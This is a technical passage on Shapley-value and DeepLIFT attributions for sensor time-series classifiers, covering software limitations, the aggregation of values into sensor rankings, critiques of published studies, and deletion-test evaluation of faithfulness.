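Shrikumar and colleagues proposed the RevealCancel rule for this problem. It treats all the positive changes entering a ReLU as one player and all the negative changes as another, computes the two players' exact Shapley values, and divides each value among the changes in that group in proportion to their size. The result is exact when each group contains only one change.

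A filter of width three on the phone data has 27 inputs, so each group usually contains many inputs. Suppose f = max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1), with x₁ = 2, x₂ = 1 and a zero background. Both changes from the background are positive, so RevealCancel puts them in one group and divides the output of 2 into 1.33 and 0.67, as the Rescale rule does. The exact Shapley values are 1.5 and 0.5, because x₂ alone leaves the output at zero.

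In one experiment, Shrikumar and colleagues used a network with two convolutional layers, global average pooling and a final dense layer, a structure similar to that of many sensor classifiers. The network's task was to detect, among other things, whether two short patterns were both present in artificial DNA sequences. The Rescale rule and integrated gradients occasionally missed one of the patterns, and using RevealCancel on the dense layer corrected this. But on the convolutional layers, the Rescale rule gave less noisy maps. RevealCancel can assign importance to inputs of a filter that never activates, and many of those inputs are noise.

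DeepLIFT's values also depend on how the programmer writes the function. The rise detector can also be written as max(x₁, x₂) − x₂. Captum handles a maximum of two varying inputs by averaging over the two orders in which they can change, so it would give the exact values, 1.5 and −0.5, for this version. For the ReLU version, it gives 2 and −1. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that DeepSHAP lacks implementation invariance, the guarantee that equivalent implementations get the same values, and suggest reserving the method for debugging and for findings that warrant closer study. Integrated gradients gives 2 and −1 for both versions, so implementation invariance doesn't make the values exact.

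### Gates, attention and normalisation

The standard TCN contains only layers that DeepLIFT handles easily. An LSTM also multiplies signals by gates that depend on the input. Suppose a gate rises from 0.2 to 0.9 while the signal it controls rises from 1 to 3. Their product rises by 2.5, from 0.2 to 2.7. Multiplying each change by the ordinary gradient at the end point gives 0.7 × 3 = 2.1 for the gate and 2 × 0.9 = 1.8 for the signal, which sum to 3.9. Multiplying each change by the average of the other factor's start and end values instead gives 1.4 for the gate and 1.1 for the signal. These sum to 2.5 and are the exact Shapley values for this product.

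Attention has the same problem in two multiplications. A transformer multiplies two sets of vectors to score how strongly positions relate, applies softmax to the scores, and multiplies the resulting weights by a third set of vectors. All three sets depend on the window. Softmax adds another problem because each weight depends on every score. If one score falls and the others stay the same, the other weights rise, and a rule that compares each weight only with its own score cannot account for that rise.

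Batch normalisation uses fixed statistics after training, so it is linear and an ordinary gradient is enough. Layer and group normalisation compute a mean and standard deviation from the current window, and dividing by that standard deviation makes these layers nonlinear. If the statistics cover all time steps, the receptive-field check also fails, because every reading can then affect the last vector.

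Attributions computed through max-pooling pass the sum check but can divide the credit wrongly between time steps. Suppose a pooling layer takes the larger of two steps, whose values are 5 and 1 in the window and 0 and 3 in the background. The output rises from 3 in the background to 5 in the window. Captum credits the whole increase of 2 to the first step, while the exact Shapley values are 3 for the first step and −1 for the second. Shrikumar and colleagues left open the question of how best to handle max-pooling, along with recurrent networks.

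### What Captum and SHAP support

Captum implements only the Rescale rule. In its 2026 source code, its DeepLIFT and DeepSHAP functions treat the main layer types as follows.

| Part of the network | Treatment in Captum |
|---|---|
| Convolution, average pooling, residual addition | Ordinary gradient, which is exact |
| ReLU, leaky ReLU, ELU, SELU, GELU, sigmoid, tanh, softplus | Rescale rule |
| Max-pooling and softmax | Special rules |
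| Products, quotients and matrix products of two varying signals | Average over the two orders |
| Built-in LSTM, GRU and simple recurrent layers | Internal steps out of reach |
| Batch normalisation after training | Ordinary gradient, which is exact |
| Layer and group normalisation | No rule, so the sum can fail |
| One activation module used more than once | Can stop with an error |

The problem in the last row can occur in an ordinary TCN if a block uses the same ReLU module in all three places. Captum stores one input and one output per module and deletes them during the backward pass, so they are missing when Captum has to use them again. Defining three separate ReLUs solves the problem without changing what the network computes.

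Captum's *FAQ* says DeepLIFT will not work properly with activations written as plain function calls, but this is partly out of date, since the newer source code handles many of them, including ReLU, tanh and softmax. Separate modules are still safer because they work with both old and new versions. For recurrent networks, Captum recommends rebuilding the layer from accessible parts. A programmer could do the same with layer normalisation, using squares, averages and reciprocal square roots, which the newer code has rules for.

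SHAP's equivalent function is DeepExplainer, which its documentation describes as an enhanced version of DeepLIFT that averages over background samples. SHAP's *PyTorch Deep Explainer MNIST example* applies it to a network with convolutions, max-pooling, ReLU and dropout. According to Captum's source code, Captum uses the same rule for products as DeepExplainer. DeepExplainer has been less reliable on recurrent networks. In an older GitHub discussion, contributors traced all-zero values for a TensorFlow LSTM to the way TensorFlow hid the layer's inner operations.

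Integrated gradients and GradientSHAP avoid most of these restrictions because they need only ordinary gradients. They work through attention, layer normalisation and reused modules, so they are easier to apply correctly to networks with gates or attention, although they make the same error as DeepLIFT on the rise detector. With a built-in LSTM on a GPU, PyTorch may be unable to compute gradients outside training mode. Captum's documentation suggests switching off cuDNN, the library that causes this.

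### Using the sum check for what it can detect

The sum check is still essential for DeepSHAP because it can reveal a layer that the software has wrongly treated as linear. tangermeme's *Attribution Trickiness and DeepLiftShap Implementations*, a tutorial for a DNA-analysis library, shows this with a convolutional network that predicts where a protein binds. The network's output passed through a custom layer that multiplied logits by their softmax probabilities. Neither tangermeme nor Captum had a rule for this layer, and the attributions missed the required sum by 0.66 to 1.40 across 20 backgrounds. After the author registered the layer, the gaps fell below one millionth.

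Captum gave no warning, and the faulty map looked plausible because it highlighted the expected binding pattern. It still highlighted a weaker version of the pattern, but the corrected map did not. Captum's newer rules for products may now handle this layer, but any nonlinear operation that has no rule can fail in the same way without warning.

The check is more reliable when run separately for each background window, as Captum's convergence delta does, because a gap of 0.5 for one window and −0.5 for another would cancel in the average. In the DNA example, rounding usually caused gaps of around 0.00001 on a GPU, while a missing rule regularly caused gaps above 0.01. These thresholds suit outputs of a similar size, and a larger gap is acceptable for a logit that changes by 20 than for a probability.

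To find errors like the one in the rise detector, the engineer has to compare DeepSHAP with a sampling estimator on a few phone windows. For each window, 100 pairs of permutations over all 1,152 cells take about 230,000 runs, or 23 seconds at 10,000 runs a second. The engineer should use the same background windows for both methods and compare totals by segment or channel, since single-cell estimates will still be noisy. If the totals differ by more than their sampling error, adding more background windows will not bring DeepSHAP closer to the Shapley values.

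## Turning attribution maps into statements about sensors

For each phone window, an estimator can return a value for every cell and every activity, which makes 9 × 128 × 6 = 6,912 values. Over all 10,299 windows, that is about 71 million. The claim "the accelerometer matters most" compares two numbers, one per sensor. An analyst gets them by aggregating values over time steps, channels, classes and windows, and each of these aggregations can change which sensor ranks first. With each sensor as a single player, the analyst no longer has to aggregate over time steps and channels, but still has to aggregate over classes and windows.

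### Time steps and channels

Suppose the accelerometer's early readings add 0.3 to the probability of "walking" and its late readings subtract 0.3, while the gyroscope adds 0.1 early and 0.1 late. The signed sums are 0 for the accelerometer and 0.2 for the gyroscope. The absolute sums are 0.6 and 0.2, so the ranking reverses. Signed sums give each sensor's net effect and add up to the output difference of 0.2. Absolute sums measure how strongly each sensor moved the output in either direction, but their total of 0.8 does not match any change in the output.

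Summing absolute values also makes sampling error look like importance, because errors of opposite sign no longer cancel. In the earlier example, KernelSHAP with 5,000 coalitions had a standard error of roughly 0.006 per cell, so a cell whose true value is near zero has an average absolute value of about 0.005. Noise alone can then sum to about 1.8 over the gyroscope's 384 cells and 3.7 over the accelerometer's 768, although the total output difference being attributed was only 0.9.

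Even with exact values, absolute sums favour sensors with more channels, since each extra channel can only raise the total. Averaging over channels removes this advantage but measures attribution per channel rather than for the whole sensor. If each of the six accelerometer channels has an absolute total of 0.10 and each of the three gyroscope channels has 0.15, the accelerometer has the higher sum (0.60 against 0.45) and the gyroscope has the higher average. The sum is more relevant to someone choosing which device to keep. The average also falls when channels duplicate information. If the network had received only the three total acceleration channels and the full 0.60 had been attributed to them, the accelerometer's average would have been 0.20 instead of 0.10.

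A useful compromise is to sum the signed SHAP values within each sensor and window, then average the absolute values of these sums over windows. Much of the sampling error then cancels, and splitting a signal into two channels no longer inflates its sensor's score. Opposite effects within a window also cancel, so the analyst should look at the time course as well.

### Classes

Averaging signed SHAP values over classes doesn't work when the values explain probabilities. The six probabilities sum to 1 whichever readings are visible, so by linearity each cell's six exact values sum to zero. Taking absolute values first avoids this but hides which class the evidence concerns. In Seldon's wine-classification tutorial, for example, the alkalinity of the ash raises the odds of one class and lowers the odds of another. An average of absolute values would show only that alkalinity matters.

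A sensor that is decisive for one activity can also drop down the ranking. Suppose the gyroscope's average absolute attribution is 0.60 for the "upstairs" logit and 0.06 for each of the other five, while the accelerometer's is 0.20 for all six. Averaged over the logits, the accelerometer ranks higher, 0.20 to 0.15, even though the gyroscope's attribution for "upstairs" is three times as large. Averaging also gives weight to classes that were never plausible. If a sensor moves the logit of an unlikely activity from −12 to −8, the activity can remain practically impossible, but the change of 4 is still included in the average.

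*Explaining a probabilistic prediction on the simplex with Shapley compositions* (2024) argues against explaining each class probability separately, because doing so ignores the probabilities' relative sizes. It instead gives each feature a vector that shifts the whole distribution. If only two classes are of interest, it is simpler to explain the difference between their logits, as in the earlier comparison of climbing stairs with walking.

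### Windows

Signed values can also cancel across windows. If the background is a random sample of the windows being explained, the model's average output is about the same on the background as on those windows. For any fixed class, the attributions summed over all sensors then average to about zero across windows, so a positive average for one sensor requires a negative average for another. Analysts can avoid this by averaging only over windows of one activity.

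Overlapping windows make a sample look larger than it is. In the phone data, most readings appear in two windows. With ten-second windows that advance by one second, a stumble appears in about ten windows. If those ten windows had identical attributions, treating them as independent would make the standard error too small by a factor of √10, or about 3.2.

Long events also outweigh short ones. With a one-second step, an alarm lasting ten minutes supplies about 20 times as many windows as one lasting 30 seconds. To find which sensor usually explains an alarm, the analyst should average within each alarm first and then across alarms. For activity data, a confidence interval should come from resampling people, because windows from the same person reflect the same gait and way of wearing the device.

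### Log-odds and probabilities

The choice of scale can reverse a ranking even within a single explanation. SHAP's *How a squashing function can effect feature importance* uses a made-up model in which input A adds 1 to the log-odds when it is above 0, and input B adds 100 when it is above 1.5. Both inputs follow a standard normal distribution, so B exceeds 1.5 only about 7% of the time. When both inputs are 0, the exact Shapley values are as follows:

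| Scale | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Log-odds | −0.5 | −6.7 |
| Probability | −0.11 | −0.03 |

B's rare jump of 100 dominates the average log-odds but cannot raise a probability above 1. *Is Shapley Explanation for a model unique?* (2021) describes similar disagreements for logistic models and adds a third output, the final yes-or-no decision.

The scale also determines how much each window counts in an average. Suppose the background window scores 0.17 and the classifier gives two other windows probabilities of 0.9999 and 0.60. Their attributions sum to 0.83 and 0.43 on the probability scale, but to 10.8 and 2.0 in log-odds. A ranking based on log-odds therefore mostly reflects the windows on which the network is most confident. Dividing each window's values by their absolute total gives every window equal weight, but it also inflates the values in windows where there was little to explain.

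*Theoretical Evaluation of Asymmetric Shapley Values for Root-Cause Analysis* (2023) recommends explaining logits rather than probabilities because probabilities are generally not additive. The argument is strongest for models that add up evidence on the log-odds scale. For a two-class naive Bayes classifier, *From Log-Odds to Shapley Values* (2026) shows that, with a suitable reference distribution, the Shapley values equal each variable's own log-odds contribution apart from a fixed shift. A TCN is not additive on either scale, but explaining a logit leaves out the interactions that softmax creates. Probabilities are better when the user cares whether the output crosses a fixed alarm threshold, such as 0.8.

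An analyst who chooses log-odds must also decide whether to convert the probabilities before or after averaging them over the background windows, since "explained in log-odds" could mean either. If two background windows have probabilities of 0.50 and 0.99, converting first gives 2.3, while averaging first gives 1.1.

### How published studies build their rankings

Recent studies of sensor data differ on nearly all these choices. *Explainable Gait Multi-Anchor Space-Aware Temporal Convolutional Networks for Gait Recognition* (2026) uses a TCN to distinguish healthy walking from seven medical conditions, based on data from motion units on the head, lower back and both feet. *MSA-TCN* (Tokas, Semwal and colleagues, 2026) presents an activity-recognition network for phones and wearables that takes up only 0.08 MB and averages 98.7% accuracy on five datasets.

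Oswal, Shinde and Murli (*Unveiling anomalies in industrial control systems*, 2025) look for attacks in the SWaT water-treatment data. They train a temporal convolutional autoencoder to reproduce normal windows and treat a large reproduction error as a sign of an anomaly. Liao and colleagues use a transformer model to classify wear in a power converter. Kurniawan, Caesarendra and colleagues (*Multi-Method Explainability for Multi-Sensor Wearable HAR*, 2026) use an LSTM to recognise 12 activities.

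| Study | Window | Channels per ranked item | Method and output | Background | Combination |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gait TCN paper | 500 steps, 36 channels | 3 | Integrated gradients, logit of predicted class | "Typically" zero or mean | Absolute values averaged over time, separately by class |
| Tokas and colleagues (abstract) | 256 steps | Not given | "Post-hoc SHAP", variant not given | Not given | Not given |
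| Oswal and colleagues | 12 steps, 51 channels | 1 | KernelSHAP, reproduction error | 100 cluster averages of normal windows | Signed values averaged over an attack's windows |
| Liao and colleagues | 512 steps, channel count unclear | 1 | GradientExplainer, four class probabilities | Not given | Absolute values averaged over time and classes, 100 windows |
| Kurniawan and colleagues | 500 steps, 23 channels | 3, or 2 for the heart signal | Integrated gradients (logit) and Shapley sampling | Zeros for integrated gradients, not given for Shapley sampling | Absolute values averaged over time, channels and windows |

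In the gait study, the top-ranked item varied by condition, which an average over classes would hide. Right-foot acceleration ranked first for Parkinson's disease and knee osteoarthritis, left-foot rotation for stroke, and head acceleration for hip osteoarthritis. But each ranked item merges three axes, and the paper does not explain how. If the merging happened before taking absolute values, opposite effects on two axes would cancel. Each unit also supplies acceleration with and without gravity, so the attribution for one movement may be split between two items.

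The paper also interprets peaks in time as phases of the walking cycle, such as mid-stance at about frame 200. But its five-second windows each contain several steps and start at arbitrary points in the cycle, so frame 200 can fall in any phase. The vague baseline may matter less, since zero and the channel mean are the same if the baseline is applied after standardisation. The paper rejects SHAP as too computationally demanding and often unstable for long series, but this objection applies more to KernelSHAP than to GradientSHAP.

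Liao and colleagues found that current and two temperatures mattered most, which they present as consistent with the physics of wear. However, they explained a version of their network with 77% accuracy, not the one that reached 93%. They also normalised the data by instance, which usually means subtracting each channel's mean within the window, here 51 milliseconds at 10,000 readings a second. If they normalised this way, the network received only tiny fluctuations in temperature, not how hot the converter was, and the agreement with physics is less convincing.

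Oswal and colleagues use one channel per device, which avoids the problem of unequal channel counts. In an attack on the chemical sensor AIT-202, that sensor's average SHAP value was almost 14 times that of the next device, a pump that shut down because of the attack. This result is clear, but the paper describes only two of the 31 attacks it detected in detail, so it gives no hit rate to compare with the ShaTS counts. The reproduction error is already an average of one error per device, so ranking devices by those errors would take a single run of the network. The paper does not test whether SHAP improves on that ranking.

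The paper also undercounts the network runs per explanation, reporting about 9,400, one per coalition. Each coalition needs a run for each of the 100 cluster averages used as background, so the true number is about 940,000.

Tokas and colleagues call the attributions "clinically meaningful" in their abstract, but the abstract gives no ranking or settings to support this. It also doesn't specify which version of the network SHAP explained. The deployed version stores its weights as 8-bit integers, but gradient-based methods would normally need the full-precision version, whose outputs can differ.

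### Where the 89% comes from

Kurniawan and colleagues report that accelerometers accounted for 89% of total attribution: 48.6% for the wrist, 22.2% for the chest and 18.2% for the ankle. In their data from ten volunteers, nine of the 23 channels (39%) come from accelerometers, six from gyroscopes, six from magnetometers and two from a heart monitor. Unequal channel counts do not explain the result, because the researchers averaged over the channels within each sensor, and summing instead would still give 89%.

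The figure comes from integrated gradients, not Shapley values, and from only 16 windows covering 12 activities. The study's Shapley analysis used 32 windows and also ranked the three accelerometers highest, but the paper shows those values only in a chart. The preprint's two versions describe that analysis differently. The first, from December 2025, describes 20 samples per feature in a space of 11,500 cells, while the second, from January 2026, treats whole sensors as the players. Both report the same leading sensors, and neither explains the change.

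Such an average can hide a sensor's effect on accuracy. The ankle magnetometer received 1.4% of the attribution, yet setting its channels to zero lowered accuracy from 98.2% to 51.1%, by far the largest drop for any sensor, and recognition of jogging fell almost to zero. The paper emphasises the agreement between its methods, but the rank correlation between its integrated-gradients shares and its accuracy drops is only 0.26, where 1 would mean the same order.

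Averaging over activities probably accounts for part of the gap. Jogging and running make up 18% of the test windows, so a random sample of 16 would include about three such windows. In the study's separate maps for these two activities, the ankle magnetometer is among the strongest signals. The choice of output may also contribute, because the attributions explain only the logit of the predicted activity, and removing the magnetometer could also cause an error by raising the logit of another activity. Explaining the difference between the two logits would show this effect.

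Windows overlap by 90%, and all the test windows come from two people. The study resampled individual windows to compute its confidence intervals, so these may be too narrow and of little use for judging how the ranking would differ for other people. A designer who kept only the accelerometers because of the 89% would be taking a risk, although retraining the network without the magnetometer might recover some of the lost accuracy.

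### Settings needed to reproduce a ranking

To reproduce a sensor ranking, a reader needs the data, the trained network and these settings:

- **Classifier:** the exact version explained, including its numerical precision and the scaling of its inputs.
- **Output:** the class or anomaly score, and whether the values explain a logit, log-odds or a probability.
- **Players:** the cells, segments or sensors that received values, and the channels behind each ranked sensor.
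- **Background:** the windows or fixed values used, how the researchers chose them, and whether they enter before or after scaling.
- **Estimator:** the method, software version and random seed, with the number of coalitions, permutations or gradient steps.
- **Combination:** the order of the sums and averages over time, channels, classes and windows, and the point at which absolute values enter.
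- **Sample:** the number of windows per class, their overlap, the number of people or events they come from, and whether the sample includes misclassified windows.

Publishing the uncombined values as well would let readers try other combinations. At four bytes per number, the full array for one phone window takes about 28 kilobytes.

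## Testing faithfulness by deleting and inserting readings

A sensor ranking can be fully reproducible and still misrepresent what the network uses. The usual check is the deletion test, and most published claims that one SHAP estimator outperforms another on sensor data rely on some version of this test.

### Two curves and their areas

To make a deletion curve, the tester starts with the recorded window, replaces its readings in order of attributed importance, and plots the classifier's output against the fraction replaced. A small area under the curve means the output fell early. For an insertion curve, the tester starts with every reading replaced and restores the recorded readings in the same order, so a large area is better.

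Suppose two accelerometer segments, a and b, together raise the output by 0.60, but only when both are visible, and a gyroscope segment, g, adds 0.35 whenever it is visible. The exact Shapley values are 0.30 each for a and b and 0.35 for g, so g ranks first.

| Order | Output during deletion | Area | Output during insertion | Area |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| g, a, b | 0.95, 0.60, 0, 0 | 0.36 | 0, 0.35, 0.35, 0.95 | 0.39 |
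| a, g, b | 0.95, 0.35, 0, 0 | 0.28 | 0, 0, 0.35, 0.95 | 0.28 |

The exact ranking scores better on the insertion test but slightly worse on the deletion test. Each curve passes through only four of the eight coalitions, while the Shapley value averages over all of them, so a slightly worse deletion score does not prove that the estimate is worse.

A fast drop in the predicted class's probability doesn't prove much by itself, because replacing any readings can ruin a prediction. In early experiments for *A comprehensive analysis of perturbation methods in explainable AI feature attribution validation*, Šimić, Veas and Sabol (2025) saw class probabilities go from 1 to 0 after minimal changes, regardless of how relevant the replaced readings were. They therefore run the test twice, once deleting the most important readings first and once the least important, and measure the gap between the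 two probability curves. Other researchers compare the most-important-first curve with one for a random order.

### InterpretTime: noise in the test and in the training

The best-known version of the test for time series is InterpretTime, a library and scoring method from Turbé, Bjelogrlic and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluation of post-hoc interpretability methods in time-series classification*. It uses only the cells with positive attributions. It replaces the top 5% of these cells with random draws from a standard normal distribution, then the top 15%, and so on up to 95% and finally all of them. At each of the 11 levels it records the relative drop in the probability of the class,

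drop = (original probability − new probability) / original probability.

The first score, here called the top score, is the area under the curve that plots this drop against the fraction of all cells replaced. Higher is better because the score measures the drop, not the remaining probability. The curve ends when the positive cells run out, so InterpretTime extends it to 100% at the last recorded drop. An explanation with few positive cells therefore scores well if replacing them causes a large drop.

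The second score also uses the bottom area, which comes from replacing the least important positive cells first. With T for the top area and B for the bottom area, it is

T(1 − B) / (T + 1 − B).

Turbé and colleagues call this a harmonic mean, but it lacks the usual factor of two, so a perfect explanation would score 0.5 instead of 1.

Adding noise in the test causes the same problem that spliced windows cause for SHAP. If the network has never seen noisy windows, its output may fall because the input is unfamiliar rather than because information was lost. Turbé and colleagues therefore train the network on noisy windows as well. In every training batch, they replace a random share of each series, between 0 and 80%, with the same kind of noise, in runs of one to seven time steps. Partly noisy test windows then resemble the training data, so they attribute any remaining drop to lost information.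 The training and test windows still differ somewhat, because the training noise is placed at random and the test noise is placed at the readings the explanation picks out.

They tested six methods on a convolutional network, a bidirectional LSTM and a transformer. The data were artificial six-channel series, single-channel recordings from a car subsystem (FordA), and averaged heartbeats from 12-lead electrocardiograms. These are the top scores for the convolutional network, the closest of the three models to a TCN.

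| Method | Artificial | FordA | Heartbeats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley sampling | 0.757 | 0.499 | 0.341 |
| DeepSHAP | 0.717 | 0.487 | 0.465 |
| GradientSHAP | 0.673 | 0.419 | 0.357 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.659 | 0.485 | 0.313 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.626 | 0.483 | 0.280 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.335 | 0.247 | 0.025 |
| Random order | 0.312 | 0.214 | 0.047 |

Across all three networks, Shapley sampling came first or tied for first in eight of nine cases. KernelSHAP did worse than a random order in four of the nine and never scored more than 0.033 above it. This is expected when a regression has thousands of unknowns (the artificial series have 3,000 cells), and it is little evidence of how KernelSHAP performs with a few dozen players.

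The order of the other methods is less certain because they did not all use the same background. GradientSHAP and DeepSHAP used 50 random test series, and the rest used a single average series. DeepSHAP's lead over DeepLIFT could therefore come from the background as much as from the method.

Turbé and colleagues also checked whether the attributions were the right size. If the replaced cells held 30% of the positive attribution, they expected replacing them to cause 30% of the total drop. No method matched this proportion, and they conclude that the values are better read as a ranking. But exact Shapley values would not match it either unless the network were additive. In the earlier two-sensor game, hiding the accelerometer lowered the probability by 0.6, although its Shapley value was 0.45.

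### The same test without noisy training

An engineer can't test an explanation of a finished network by retraining the network, because that produces a different one. Serramazza, Le Nguyen and Ifrim (2024) therefore dropped the noisy training in *Improving the Evaluation and Actionability of Explanation Methods for Multivariate Time Series*. They explained MiniRocket and three deep networks: ResNet, a ResNet variant that compares channels, and ConvTran, a transformer.

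The original test stopped working on the artificial data. As the noise increased, all four classifiers assigned every series to the same class. For ConvTran, the top scores of nine explanation methods were between 0.439 and 0.463, while a random order scored 0.444.

They used six replacements: standard normal noise, zeros, the overall mean, the mean for each channel and time step, and Gaussian noise matched to each of those two means. They discarded a replacement if explanations did not beat a random order by at least 15% when it was used, and averaged the scores from the rest. On the artificial data, all three kinds of noise failed this check. The rule assumes that at least some of the explanations are good. If all of them were bad, it could reject replacements that were sound.

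They also computed attributions for segments, cutting each channel into 5, 10, 15 or 20 equal segments, giving every cell its segment's value, and averaging the results over the four sizes. For ResNet on the artificial data, this cut the time for Shapley sampling from 27 minutes to 32 seconds and raised its top score from 0.466 to 0.625. The score for a random order fell from 0.321 to 0.172, so the lead over random order tripled. The random score probably fell because scattered cells damage every event in the series a little, while random segments leave most events whole.

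Segments made less difference on real recordings. The table lists ResNet's top scores for accelerometer data from jumps and for body positions during the military press.

| Method | Jump, cells | Jump, segments | Press, cells | Press, segments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley sampling | 0.648 | 0.634 | 0.583 | 0.641 |
| GradientSHAP | 0.575 | – | 0.529 | – |
| Integrated gradients | 0.574 | – | 0.574 | – |
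| DeepSHAP | 0.572 | – | 0.540 | – |
| Feature ablation | 0.531 | 0.577 | 0.534 | 0.500 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.420 | 0.431 | 0.485 | 0.533 |
| Random order | 0.365 | 0.212 | 0.440 | 0.443 |

Shapley sampling, judged by the better of its two versions, ranked first for all four classifiers on both of these datasets and on the electrocardiograms. Serramazza and colleagues give the electrocardiograms little weight because a simple classifier that ignores time order was almost as accurate there. Feature ablation is often good enough for a quick first look, and with segments on the jump data it took 0.2 seconds, compared with 5.1 seconds for Shapley sampling.

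### When each replacement picks a different winner

These averages hide a disagreement. For ConvTran on the press data, with 15 segments per channel, three kinds of noise produced three different winners.

| Method | Standard normal | Matched to each time step | Matched to the whole dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley sampling | 0.871 | 0.549 | 0.674 |
| Feature ablation | 0.776 | 0.608 | 0.699 |
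| Feature permutation | 0.653 | 0.654 | 0.633 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.681 | 0.484 | 0.656 |
| Random order | 0.522 | 0.289 | 0.565 |

Feature permutation hides readings by shuffling them between series. It ranked last of the four methods under the first kind of noise and best under the second. The 15% rule removed the third kind from the main results, but the other two still give different rankings. Serramazza and colleagues chose this example as their worst case, and they say averaging reduces the problem but doesn't solve it.

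### Keeping the top channels and retraining

They then tried a test that needs no replacement values. The full press data has 50 channels, the horizontal and vertical positions of 25 body parts. They averaged ConvTran's attributions over time steps and series and kept the eight highest-ranked channels, which were the same for Shapley sampling and feature ablation. They then trained five classifiers from scratch on those channels alone. Each figure is the best accuracy from five training runs.

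| Channels kept | ResNet variant | ResNet | ConvTran | MiniRocket | ROCKET |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 chosen by attribution | 0.771 | 0.746 | 0.828 | 0.810 | 0.855 |
| 8 chosen by experts | 0.781 | 0.771 | 0.844 | 0.769 | 0.831 |
| 14 chosen by a selection algorithm | 0.573 | 0.650 | 0.808 | 0.791 | 0.836 |
| All 50 | 0.504 | 0.615 | 0.831 | 0.805 | 0.823 |

This is a good result for someone who wants a smaller model, since the channels chosen from an explanation that took about a minute to compute did roughly as well as the experts' selection. It is a weak test of faithfulness, though, because good accuracy after retraining doesn't show that the original ConvTran relied on these eight channels. The experts' set also works, and it shares only three channels with the set chosen by attribution (the vertical positions of both elbows and the right wrist). A comparison with eight random channels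 would have helped, because part of the large gain for the two ResNets may come simply from having fewer channels.

### A score that works for one class

Suppose a tester replaces the most important phone readings with channel means. In a walking window, those readings become a flat line that looks like sitting, so the probability of "walking" drops. A sitting window still looks like sitting after the replacement, so even a perfect explanation of "sitting" would score close to zero.

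Baer, Grau and colleagues (2025), in *Class-Dependent Perturbation Effects in Evaluating Time Series Attributions*, measured how common this is. They trained ResNet and InceptionTime, a convolutional network with filters of several widths, on four single-channel datasets: FordA, the similar FordB, Wafer (sensor data from chip making) and ElectricDevices, which has seven classes. They tested five attribution methods on 300 series per class: plain gradients, SmoothGrad (gradients averaged over noisy copies of the input), integrated gradients, GradientSHAP and occlusion.

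To compute their score, they replace up to half of each series in steps of 2%, once starting with the most important readings and once with the least important. The score is the average gap between the two resulting probability curves. It ranges from −1 to 1, where 0 means that the order made no difference. They also report a class-adjusted score, which subtracts half the difference between the classes' scores. With two classes of equal size, the adjusted score equals the worse class's score, so the better class's score can be calculated from it and the average. The table shows the results for GradientSHAP when zeros replace the readings.

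| Dataset and network | Average | Better class | Worse class |
|---|---|---|---|
| FordA, ResNet | 0.072 | 0.142 | 0.002 |
| FordA, InceptionTime | 0.149 | 0.298 | 0.000 |
| FordB, ResNet | 0.031 | 0.057 | 0.005 |
| FordB, InceptionTime | 0.081 | 0.147 | 0.015 |
| Wafer, ResNet | 0.050 | 0.089 | 0.011 |
| Wafer, InceptionTime | 0.050 | 0.064 | 0.036 |

On both Ford datasets, almost all of the score came from one class. The largest gaps between classes were wider still, such as the one for occlusion on Wafer with InceptionTime, where the two classes scored about 0.54 and 0.02. Replacements with high average scores often had the widest gaps.

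Baer and colleagues suspect that the networks associate particular replacement values with particular classes. This fits the earlier finding that ROCKET is usually confident about the class of an all-zero series. Their test of constant values also supports it. On FordB, with InceptionTime and occlusion, the worse class scored 0.039 when the constant was 0.5 and −0.076 when it was −1. If the effect came only from losing information, the sign of the constant should matter much less.

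Unequal class sizes make the average harder to interpret. If an explanation scores 0.40 on faults and 0 on normal windows, its average is 0.20 on a balanced sample but 0.02 in a plant where 95% of windows are normal. Studies should therefore report scores by class. The adjusted score is less useful with six activities than with two because it averages over all pairs of classes, which can hide poor results for one class.

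A low score for one class does not necessarily mean that its explanations are bad. A detector may classify a window as normal because it detects no sign of a fault, in which case removing particular readings would not change the classification. Researchers cannot distinguish this case from a failed explanation using real recordings, so the same group's follow-up, *Why Do Class-Dependent Evaluation Effects Occur with Time Series Feature Attributions?* (2025), used synthetic data.

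### Grading an explanation with its own assumption

SHAP computes its values by replacing readings, and the deletion test evaluates those values the same way, as Blücher, Vielhaben and Strodthoff (2024) point out in *Decoupling Pixel Flipping and Occlusion Strategy for Consistent XAI Benchmarks*. If both also use the same replacement values, a good score may reflect that shared choice.

This happens even with a linear model and exact Shapley values. Let f = 3a + g, where the accelerometer reading a is 1 and the gyroscope reading g is 4, so the output is 7. With zeros as the background, the Shapley values are 3 for a and 4 for g. If the background is the channel means, say 0 for a and 3 for g, the Shapley values are 3 and 1, and the ranking reverses.

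| Test replaces readings with | Output after deleting a first | Output after deleting g first |
|---|---|---|
| Zeros | 4 | 3 |
| Channel means | 4 | 6 |

Each explanation does better on the test that uses its own background. Neither is wrong about the model, and the test can't show which background suits the user's question.

In *Back to the Baseline*, Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2025) proved a similar result for whole families of methods. For linear models, replacing deleted inputs with zeros makes integrated gradients and occlusion optimal on the deletion test, while adding uniform noise instead makes plain gradients optimal. They then ranked more than 15 methods on an image classifier and found that the deletion ranking depended heavily on how the deleted inputs were replaced.

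The insertion ranking was much steadier, but that may not be a good reason to prefer it. Insertion starts from an input made entirely of replacements, and about 80% of its score built up while the images were still unlike anything in the training data. Picard and colleagues argue that the test mainly favours methods that quickly make the image look normal again. Their work is on images, but a window of constant readings is probably just as unlike a sensor network's training data.

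Time-series results also depend on what replaces the deleted readings. In the study by Baer and colleagues, which tested InceptionTime on Wafer, occlusion scored 0.278 and GradientSHAP 0.050 when zeros replaced the readings, but occlusion scored −0.204 and GradientSHAP 0.177 when noise did. The starkest example is GRAIL, which wins with its own generator and loses with a splice. GroupSegment-SHAP fills hidden readings with channel means, and so does the test it was scored on, so its lead is most reliable over methods that use the same filling.

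Using the same replacement for SHAP and the deletion test can also confirm an artefact. If a network lowers the probability of "walking" at any abrupt jump, SHAP will credit segments whose removal creates a jump. The deletion test will create the same jump and report a large drop in probability. Both results are accurate for spliced windows, but neither shows how the network responds to a real walk.

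When the replacements match, the test is a legitimate way to compare two estimators with the same players and background. A clear difference in score can reveal sampling noise, as it did for KernelSHAP. Problems arise when researchers use the score to choose between backgrounds or imputers.

### Several replacements, or a new network

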